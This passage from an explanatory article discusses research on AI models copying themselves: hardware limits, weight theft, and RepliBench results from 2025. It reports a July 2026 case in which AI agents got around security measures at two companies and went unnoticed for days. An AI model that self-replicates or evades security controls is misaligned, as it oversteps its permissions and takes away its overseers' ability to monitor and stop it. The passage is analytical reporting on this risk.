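The results suggest that programs copying themselves, an old worry, is becoming a less remote possibility. The researchers told the models what to do, so the results do not show that a model would try to copy itself unprompted, which the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom predict. A model that succeeded in copying itself would still depend on existing computers, unlike the physical replicators that Drexler imagined. Each copy of a model like Kimi K3 needs eight data-centre GPUs, which are much harder to obtain unnoticed than the idle office computers that Xerox's worms used. A smaller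 model would need less hardware, and it would not have to steal its weights if its developer had published them.

The Hugging Face incident makes the 2025 test results less reassuring about newer models. In July 2026 agents got around real security measures at two companies, and OpenAI took days to notice. The best model tested in RepliBench dates from February 2025, so its failures are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 could do.
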